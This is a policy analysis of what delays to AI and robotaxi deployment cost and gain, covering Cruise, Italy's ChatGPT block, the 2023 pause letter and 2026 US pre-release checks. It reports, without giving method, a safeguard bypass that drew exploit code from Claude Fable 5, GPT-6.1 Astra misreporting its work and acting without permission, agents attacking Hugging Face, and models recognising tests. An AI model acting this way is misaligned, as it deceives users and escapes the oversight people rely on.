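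The same shortcut comes close to RAND's result. With 37,000 deaths a year, 80 percent of miles automated and cars 90 percent safer, each year of delay leads to about 27,000 more deaths. RAND's two scenarios differ by 26,000 deaths for each of the twenty years. The figures are close partly by luck, since RAND also assumed that Americans would drive more and would adopt the cars faster after a late launch.

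Delay does much less harm at present because there are so few self-driving cars. Waymo estimated that its cars, driving just over 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Taking them off the road for a year would therefore result in about 45 more such crashes across all its cities.

These estimates assume that automated miles replace human ones. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, but because their injury rate per mile is about a fifth of the human rate, total injuries would still fall unless they drove at least five miles for every human mile they replaced. The benefit shrinks more if passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train.

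### The Cruise accident

Kalra thought the right safety standard for allowing self-driving cars on the road lay somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She did not recommend allowing them as soon as they beat the average driver, and warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, which might lead to the most deaths.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most crashes, but the car had not detected that someone was underneath it.

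California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and officials accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging properly. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

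The accident ended Cruise's robotaxi service but did not cause a years-long halt across the industry. Waymo had driven about 7 million driverless miles by the end of that October and has since driven nearly forty times as far. It might have grown even faster without the public distrust that Cruise created. Much of the damage also came from Cruise's concealment, which a stricter safety threshold would not have prevented.

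The fear of a backlash can still justify some delay, and the break-even method shows how much. If a disaster would set the technology back five years, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 20 percentage points. For a one-month inspection, a reduction of 2 points is enough. Short checks are therefore much easier to defend than long bans, even for someone who takes the risk of a backlash seriously.

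Cars that are safe on average can also have a specific defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars passed school buses with their red lights flashing. In Austin, one stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said in 2025 that it had updated the software in all affected cars by mid-November, but most of the known violations happened after that. In November 2026, federal regulators began investigating why the fix had failed. Even if the cars prevent many more injuries than they cause, regulators have good reason to demand a repair.

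### Rules in 2026

Some of the remaining barriers have little to do with safety. In New York City, a company needs both city and state approval to test driverless cars (Khalifeh, 2026, *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes Waymo's exclusion from the city to opposition from the mayor, labour unions and the taxi lobby. Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services after a union representing 70,000 gig workers objected, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026).

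Protecting drivers' incomes is a legitimate aim, but a ban for that purpose leads to just as many injuries as one adopted out of caution. Either way, the injuries belong in the comparison, along with less harmful ways to help drivers, such as retraining or compensation.

The Minneapolis city council voted to require a person in every autonomous vehicle, which would have removed much of the reason to run robotaxis. The mayor vetoed the ordinance, and in October the council failed to override the veto (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026). California chose a narrower rule. It will fine companies whose robotaxis block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026), but it won't keep other robotaxis off the road.

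### Learning from small failures

Regulators can reasonably learn from experience with robotaxis because the failures are local, observable and usually correctable. A crash hurts a few people, and the company must report it. Engineers can then change the software in every car, and a regulator can suspend one company while its competitors keep driving. A city could allow a hundred cars, count the injuries, and then decide whether to allow a thousand, without modeling 500 futures as RAND did.

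Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* notes that RAND's model leaves out the possibility that terrorists could hack the cars and use them as weapons. A hacker who controlled a fleet of thousands of cars could do enormous harm before anyone could learn from a smaller failure.

If AGI is impossible, many AI products will probably resemble robotaxis in that engineers can fix them after they fail, and long delays will often do more harm than they prevent. If AGI is possible and dangerous, its first serious failure might be impossible to contain or reverse. Waymo's record cannot show how likely that is, because robotaxis do not resist repair the way a dangerous AGI might.

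## Spring 2023: Italy's ChatGPT ban and the call for a six-month pause

Within a few days in March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority caused ChatGPT to go offline across the country, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. The Italian block lasted four weeks, and economists have measured some of the harm it did. No leading lab adopted the pause, so its harms and benefits are a matter of judgment, though later events help in assessing them.

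### Why Italy blocked ChatGPT

On March 20, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories and personal details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while it investigated. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four complaints behind the order. The table sets them beside the changes OpenAI made before the block ended, as described by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) and in Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

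| Complaint | Change before the block ended |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data | A fuller privacy policy, which new users could read before signing up |
| It had no legal basis for training models on personal data | Online forms for refusing the use of one's data in training |
| ChatGPT gave false information about real people | A way to have inaccurate information erased |
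| Nothing kept out children under 13 | Users had to confirm that they were over 13 and, if minors, had a parent's consent |

In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante set nine demands and promised to suspend the block once OpenAI met the first seven, which were due by April 30. OpenAI restored the service on April 28. The other two demands had later deadlines. OpenAI had to submit a plan for proper age checks, since the initial check relied on the age users declared, and run a media campaign telling Italians that it had probably collected their data.

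The Garante wanted to protect privacy and children, and none of the complaints concerned misalignment. Its order withheld a finished product in one country without delaying any new model. The block is therefore evidence about what people lose without access to AI, but not about whether misalignment is a real risk.

The legal dispute went on for three more years. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the fine in March 2026. It ruled that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish regulator, because OpenAI had acquired a recognised European base in Ireland while the case was running. The ruling was about jurisdiction and did not decide whether the privacy complaints were right.

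### What the block cost

The block came without warning and applied only in Italy. This made it a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that affects one group but not a similar one. Researchers could compare how Italians and other Europeans changed after March 31.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, studied programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They published a first analysis in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) and replaced it with a larger one in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied listed companies and the analysts who follow them.

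| Study | Who was compared | Effect of the block | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | About 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France | Chance of releasing software fell by about half, among users who listed an employer or other organisation | Two working days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | No significant change in overall output | Four working days studied |
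| Bertomeu and colleagues, share prices | 228 Italian firms and 228 similar firms elsewhere in Europe | Firms most exposed to AI lost about 9% relative to less exposed ones | No notable recovery within two months |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, analysts | 177 analysts of 112 Italian firms, based in Italy or abroad | Those in Italy were about 11 points less likely to issue a forecast in a month | Measured during the block |

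The halving of software releases is the most dramatic result but also the least reliable. Releases are rare, and the share of users making one on a given day fell from about 2.4 percent to 1.2 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at four measures of activity in two groups of programmers, and only this one showed a clear drop. The second version included more than four times as many people and found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of work, though programmers closed about a third fewer "issues", GitHub's name for reported bugs and other tasks.

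The second version also reports that less experienced users, meaning those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, surprisingly became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. Project owners also accepted more of the code these users proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave beginners faulty code whose errors they could not recognise. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39 percent of the time. They also allow that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. Under either explanation, the result is weak evidence of what would happen if users lost the much better coding tools of 2026.

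Many Italians got around the block. The simplest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9 percent over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky first thought programmers had lost output because they spent those two days looking for a way around the block. But many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so the block probably held better in large companies than in people's homes.

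A month without ChatGPT cannot explain a 9 percent fall in share prices. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit should lower its value by about 0.6 percent. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block damaged confidence in how Italy would regulate AI in future, which would explain why prices did not recover when ChatGPT returned. Something unrelated to the block may also have been hurting these firms. Bertomeu and colleagues tested one such possibility, that exposed firms react more to bad national news, by looking at a downgrade of Italy's credit outlook in August 2022, and found that exposed firms did not fall behind then.

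The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly. Small and young firms lost about 7 percent relative to large and old ones, so the block may have protected established companies from newcomers. If so, part of the 9 percent was a transfer between Italian firms rather than a loss to Italy.

The evidence on financial analysis is firmer, because Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same company, so anything that happened to the company affected both groups. In the peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), they used AI-text detection software to confirm that analysts in Italy had used AI less during the block. Their forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, a sign that investors were less sure what the shares were worth.

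### Was the block worth it?

In *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), Jeremy Bertomeu criticizes the Garante for consulting neither the people affected nor elected officials. He says regulators should always weigh costs against benefits before acting.

A rough calculation suggests that the answer is less obvious than he implies. Suppose ChatGPT was adding 0.1 percent to Italian output, a generous estimate for a four-month-old product that many people could still reach. Italy produces a little over €2 trillion a year, so four weeks without ChatGPT would cost about €160 million, or less than €3 per Italian. The block would break even if the new privacy rights were worth that much to the average person. They may have been, especially as OpenAI gave users across Europe the right to refuse the use of their data for training.

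Bertomeu's criticism applies better to the Garante's method. The Garante could have issued its nine demands on March 30, with the same deadline and the threat of a block if OpenAI missed it. For the last two demands, it used deadlines alone. OpenAI might have moved more slowly without the pressure, but Italians would have kept the service while the company made the changes.

### From four weeks in Italy to a long global halt

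Simply multiplying these figures is not a reliable way to estimate the effect of a longer or wider stop. Extending the first GitHub result over six months would imply that half of all software releases would disappear, although output in the same study was back to normal by the third working day.

The Italian figures are too low for several reasons. People evaded the block, and programmers still had GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. (Kreitmeir and Raschky also count Google's chatbot Bard among the alternatives, but Bertomeu and colleagues note that Google did not launch it in Europe until July.) Few firms had reorganised their work around ChatGPT, whereas many now depend on such systems. People could also postpone a task for four weeks instead of abandoning it. Most importantly, the block delayed no new model, so the figures exclude the largest loss from a long halt, which is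 whatever later models would have done.

Other features make the figures too high. The ban disrupted programmers mostly because it surprised them, so a halt announced months ahead would cause less disruption. Share prices fell relative to those of firms in countries that still had ChatGPT, and some of that fall could reflect business that investors expected to go to foreign competitors. A worldwide halt would not give foreign firms that advantage.

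Italy's block, like the closing of a working reactor, also took away something people were already using. The pause proposed that spring would have left existing tools available.

### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest public model, that same month. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent specialists to audit. Existing products would stay on sale, and research on other kinds of AI could continue. More than 1,000 technology leaders, including Elon Musk, signed within days, according to International Intrigue's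 *Italy bans ChatGPT while Brussels watches closely*. Bengio also signed.

The threshold was vague. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, and a model's abilities are hard to predict before training ends, so an inspector could not have said with confidence which planned models were "more powerful".

The labs kept working, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google merged its two main AI research groups that month, and in May it said it was training a new model called Gemini. A six-month pause would therefore have held back Google more than OpenAI, and might have protected OpenAI's lead over its closest rival.

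### What six months would have cost

At most, the pause could have delayed every later model by six months. In December 2026, the world would then have roughly the AI it had in June 2026. Many of the past half-year's mathematical results and the attack on Hugging Face would not have happened yet, and whatever medical and commercial gains the newest models bring would also come later.

The actual loss would probably have been smaller, because people had barely begun to use the models that already existed. An essay that spring in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, used this point to argue against pausing. It argued that programmers were nowhere near the full potential even of the previous generation of models, so a pause could not prevent the social disruption already on its way. That is a fair objection to the hope that a pause would protect jobs. But it also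 weakens the complaint that a great deal would have been lost, since companies could have spent the six months finding new uses for GPT-4.

The essay's other objection is that no international body could have enforced a worldwide pause, and if America alone had stopped, its rivals would have caught up. In spring 2023 nobody had begun to negotiate a worldwide pause, and six months is a short time to reach an agreement.

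### What anyone could have done with the time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now wants the industry to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he writes that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models could not act coherently in the world, and they were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers now have plenty of real misbehaviour to examine in today's models.

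Amodei has an interest in this verdict, since Anthropic was one of the labs that did not pause. He also overstates it, because training from human feedback had already shown that useful work was possible on weak models. But he is right about the dangers that matter most to the case for slowing. For example, no experiment on GPT-4 in 2023 could have shown how to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

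Katja Grace had anticipated the point in an AI Impacts essay published three months before the letter. She listed the objection that safety work may be most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, so the best plan is to get as close as possible and then stop. That plan is risky because developers have to recognise when they are close. Grace also warned against the habit of treating temporary delays as worthless.

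### Stockpiled computing power

Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the argument that AI is easy to control, claimed in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would do harm, not just waste time. She argued that researchers learn to align models by testing ideas on them, and a pause would limit those tests to GPT-4 or weaker systems. Meanwhile chips would keep improving, so labs could train a far stronger model as soon as the pause ended. She also expected research to move underground or to countries with looser rules.

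To illustrate the argument about chips, suppose a lab finishes a new model every six months, and each uses twice the computing power of the last because the lab steadily adds chips. The lab then pauses training from April to September 2023 but keeps buying chips.

| Date | Computing power of the new model without a pause | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| September 2023 | 2 | No new model |
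| March 2024 | 4 | 4 |

The March 2024 model still arrives on time, so the pause removes only the September model. Researchers would have had six months to find problems in that moderately strong system. Instead, developers jump from size 1 to size 4, and if 4 is the first dangerous size, the pause has made matters worse. The public also loses six months' use of the September model.

In practice, the pause would have worked better than Belrose's argument suggests. Developers learn from each model how to build the next, and income from each model helps pay for the next one's chips, so a lab that skipped a step would probably have reached the next one late. A government could also have limited chip purchases as well as training. Belrose's argument is therefore strong against a pause on training alone, but much weaker against one that also covers hardware.

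Her point about lost research applies mainly to longer pauses. Even without a pause, outside researchers had no clearly stronger model than GPT-4 to study during those six months, and the proposed pause would have let them keep studying GPT-4. A pause of several years would have set their research back much more.

### The case for buying time for institutions

Defenders of the letter can reply that much of the pause was meant to give governments time to act. The signatories wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, audits, and rules on who pays when AI causes harm. Officials can draft such measures without a deceptive model to study. Amodei himself counts more time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now, and it would have been a benefit in 2023 too.

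Governments built some of these institutions without a pause. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and European Union negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December. A six-month pause would have ended before either event. It could still have given each institution up to six more months before the next generation of models arrived, but the labs' growing stock of chips would have shortened that delay.

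It is also unclear whether governments would have used the time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made politicians pay attention to AI, and that attention might have drifted during a quiet six months. The letter helped put extreme risks from AI on the public agenda without delaying any model, so some of the benefit its defenders claim for a pause may have come from the request alone.

### When a pause is empty

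In the break-even formula, a pause that changes nothing has an r of zero, and no probability of danger can justify it. A very small r can also be too low to justify a pause at any probability. Suppose the six months had cost $100 billion and lowered the chance of catastrophe in the dangerous world by 0.001 percentage points. With the loss set at $3.4 quadrillion, the benefit would be $34 billion even if the danger were certain, and the pause would need another $66 billion in side benefits to break even. A person can therefore believe that AI threatens human survival and still have good reason to oppose the 2023 pause.

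For a pause in training to reduce the danger, safety research has to progress faster than labs build up the capacity to train stronger models. If labs keep adding chips and researchers run only the experiments they would have run anyway, the danger will still be there when the pause ends.

The conditions for ending a pause matter just as much, and Italy's block was better designed in this respect, although it dealt with a different problem. The Garante told OpenAI what to change and by when, and lifted the block once OpenAI had done so. The signatories of the letter gave a minimum length and a list of worthy aims, but named no body to decide whether the labs had met them. A regulator can check whether a website has an opt-out form, but in 2023 there was no agreed test of whether a model stronger than GPT-4 was safe. A pause might have lasted many years if it had to wait for such a test, and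 ending it on a fixed date would have let the labs resume whether or not anyone had learned how to make the next model safer.

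## US checks before release in 2026

In 2026 the US government gained considerable influence over when American companies release their most powerful AI models, although Congress had passed no law requiring government permission. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, that the administration has not published its rules. Outsiders therefore don't know which models the rules cover or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

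Conner argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that several steps together had the same effect as a licence, though no single step created one. The President invited developers to submit models for testing. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks after that OpenAI agreed to limit a release. Conner reads Anthropic's treatment as an implicit threat to every other developer.

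The White House disputes this. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. That may be formally right, but a company that has just seen the government shut down a rival's product has a strong reason to agree to a request. Once it agrees, it also has no order to challenge in court.

### The June order

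President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a check in three stages:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, runs a classified test of a model's hacking ability. Its director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
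2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, the President could not have imposed licensing without a statute authorising it, and the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But the Commerce Department could already use export controls against Anthropic, so the absence of mandatory licensing protects developers less than it seems to.

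The order concerns hacking rather than misalignment. People can use AI to break into computers whether or not AGI is possible, so the check could be worthwhile in all three possible worlds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* says the order aims to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. It expects this to be difficult, because finding a flaw is often easier than getting everyone to install the fix. For example, a 30-day head start would do little for a hospital that takes three months to update its software.

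### Anthropic's withdrawn models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the government barred foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

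The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that an export control on Anthropic could not affect.

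If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable gave almost no protection against the technique Amazon had found, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Officials might also have reasoned that a model with one weakness in its safeguards could have others, and wanted time to check. That is a reasonable argument for delay, but it applies poorly to Mythos, because only approved defenders had access to it and they lost their best tool for finding flaws.

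The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic might have built the same filter under a deadline, without anyone losing access. The Garante could similarly have given OpenAI a deadline in 2023.

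### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, citing security concerns, had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI complied and released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

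OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the strongest version could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack without help in its tests. OpenAI accepted the restriction as a short-term step but opposed making it the normal procedure, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra on its own initiative, after planning to launch it in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI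 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Users lost a model that was better at writing and at finishing long tasks on its own. But they didn't wait long, because OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This is the only one of the three cases that concerned misalignment, and OpenAI had good reason to act even if misalignment can never cause a catastrophe. A customer who asks an AI agent to update a database needs to know whether it did so. A company could lose more by selling an agent that misreports its work than by delaying the release for a month.

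| Case | Who went without | How long | Danger cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | All users worldwide | 19 days | A way around the safeguards against hacking |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved cyber defenders | 14 days for some American organisations, longer for others | The same |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except approved partners | 13 days | Unspecified security concerns |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | All of OpenAI's customers | Never released; a successor came in November | Deception and unauthorised actions |

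The June restrictions withheld finished models, which does not by itself delay later ones. In response to the Hugging Face attack, however, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, according to its *Path to Astra*. It restarted one large run on August 28, more than five weeks after discovering the attack.

### Losses that nobody has counted

Neither the companies' accounts nor their critics give a figure for what users, rivals or defenders lost. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models. That is plausible, and Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important security tests just as the ban ended. This suggests that customers had an alternative, but it doesn't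 show how many switched.

Economists could try to measure the losses as they did after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Fable disappeared without warning, which helps, but it disappeared everywhere, so there is no unaffected country to compare with. Researchers would have to compare programmers who relied on Anthropic with similar programmers who used another company's model. For GPT-5.6, they could compare approved companies with the rest, but the government did not choose them at random, and large technology firms were probably doing well anyway.

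A 30-day wait for a new model would cost the US roughly $2.5 billion. This assumes that American output is about $30 trillion a year and that the model adds a generous 0.1 percent to it beyond what the model it replaces contributes. On the same assumptions, the 19 days without Fable would have cost about $1.6 billion, and less if people switched easily to other models.

### What safety rules cost a developer

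Companies also pay for the testing itself. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, objected to Scott Alexander that coordination slows a whole organisation. Alexander replied that his estimate of 1 to 2 percent of training costs already allowed for this, because he had multiplied the cost of the tests alone by ten. Raising the estimate again would count the slowdown twice.

Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 percent as a reasonable insider's estimate of the extra cost, but denied that friction works like a tax. He called it "a structural limit on velocity", meaning it restricts how fast the whole organisation can try things and learn, so the harm can grow out of proportion to the money spent.

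To illustrate the difference, suppose a model from one large training run costs $1 billion and takes six months to develop, and each month on sale brings $100 million more profit than the old model would have.

| Effect of the rule | Cost to the developer | Share of the training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | $1 million | 0.1% |
| Alexander's estimate with friction included | $10 million | 1% |
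| Development takes 5 percent longer (nine days) | $30 million | 3% |
| A 30-day wait before release | $100 million | 10% |

OpenAI's spending gives some support for the top row. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. That figure excludes the staff and the outside experts who attacked the model by hand. OpenAI has not said what the model cost to train.

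Krishnan's concern becomes more serious over several generations of models. If each model takes a lab 1 percent longer, the lab is about 18 days behind schedule after five years. At 10 percent, it is about five and a half months behind, which could be enough to lose a lead over Chinese developers. Neither writer has measured which figure is closer to the real delay. Researchers could test this by comparing how long companies take to turn an idea into a released model before and after a rule takes effect.

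A reader of Krishnan's blog pointed out that the leading labs already do most of what Alexander wanted, including outside testing before release. A law requiring these practices would add little burden for those labs, and would improve safety mainly by stopping them from dropping the practices when competition gets fierce.

Alexander made a larger concession about the original argument, saying tentatively that in most possible worlds regulation is somewhere between neutral and harmful. He still favours it because it prevents extinction or something comparably terrible in a minority of worlds, which he considers too likely to dismiss as Pascalian. He called giving up safety rules for a 1 or 2 percent gain in speed "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". Krishnan answered that this is true only in some worlds, and doubted that the particular rules under discussion would do much good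 even there. In the break-even formula, they disagree more about r, the amount by which a rule reduces the danger, than about C.

### Discretion without published criteria

A rule can also do harm by giving officials power they might abuse. The test for whether a model is covered is classified. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. A developer can ask the government about a particular model, but that does little to help a company decide years ahead what to build.

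The administration completed the wider framework in early August, according to Conner, and declined to publish it. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

Conner describes how such secrecy could be abused. The government could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but before the June ban, the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. Conner allows that the ban may have been legitimate, but without published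 criteria, outsiders cannot tell a sound security decision from retaliation.

People who usually oppose regulation share the concern. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order an imperfect step in the right direction but warned that officials could use their discretion against companies in conflict with the administration.

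This cost could easily exceed the cost of testing. If a secret system carried a 1 percent chance of abuse that did $500 billion of damage, its expected cost would be $5 billion, or 500 times Alexander's $10 million for one model. Nobody has a sound basis for the 1 percent or the $500 billion. But the harm is real whether or not AGI is possible or misalignment is a danger, and it would arguably be worst if AI becomes extremely powerful, because control over its release would then be worth more.

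In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) says she thinks the government could publish its rules while keeping its tests secret. She points to export controls on encryption, which for decades gave companies a public threshold for key length while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She also wants a maximum review period, after which a company may release its model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Developers would receive written reasons and could appeal.

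### Large firms and open models

Safety rules can concentrate power in companies as well as in government. Some compliance work costs about the same regardless of a developer's size. If it costs $10 million, it adds 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 10 percent to that of a $100 million one. Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards staff in the month before Fable's launch by moving people from other teams, which a start-up with 30 engineers could not do.

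A threshold based on hacking ability should exempt most small developers, and the restrictions in June fell on two of the leading companies, which helped their competitors. Large customers benefited more clearly than large developers. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had early access by August, under unpublished criteria, and expects researchers and smaller firms to lack the standing to negotiate for it. A bank with early access could test its systems against the newest model while a smaller bank waited, which would give hackers more reason to attack the smaller bank.

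Open-weight models raise a harder problem because their developers publish the numbers that make them up, called weights, and anyone can download these and run the model on their own computers. The government could withdraw Fable because Anthropic controlled access to it, but it could not have recalled a published model. Developers lose control once the weights are out, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A check before release is therefore the last one that can work, so a cautious official has reason to make it strict or to block publication altogether.

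Blocking open models would push researchers and small companies toward a few large suppliers, the outcome that Narayanan and Kapoor fear from nonproliferation, and would not affect models that foreign companies publish. Its legal basis is also uncertain. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. If AGI is impossible, a ban on open models would sacrifice competition and independent research mainly to reduce ordinary misuse. The case for strict checks is much stronger if AGI is possible and dangerous, because publishing one such model could be an irreversible mistake.

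### Testing as cheap insurance

Defenders of light testing can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that it is cheap insurance. A test that costs $10 million per model is worth the money if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by at least 0.1 percentage points. A 30-day wait that costs $2.5 billion would have to lower that chance by 25 percentage points, so it is far harder to justify unless it also reduces a much larger danger. If the danger is the $3.4 quadrillion loss used earlier, the wait would need to cut the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 in 1.4 million.

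Much of the wait is also avoidable. Developers already spend weeks attacking their own models before release, and government testers could work at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models since 2024. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites this testing in recommending a voluntary approach over compulsory approval. A thorough early test of Fable's safeguards might have found Amazon's technique before any customer depended on the model.

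Testing also produces evidence, which may be reassuring. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous hacking ability, and their test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1 percent. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Test quality therefore matters a great deal, especially for misalignment, because models increasingly show signs of recognizing when they are being tested.

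NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order lays the groundwork for a workable mandatory system because it sets up a government benchmark for measuring when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The same benchmark could show that a model is far below that threshold, but people outside government would need to see the results. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments.

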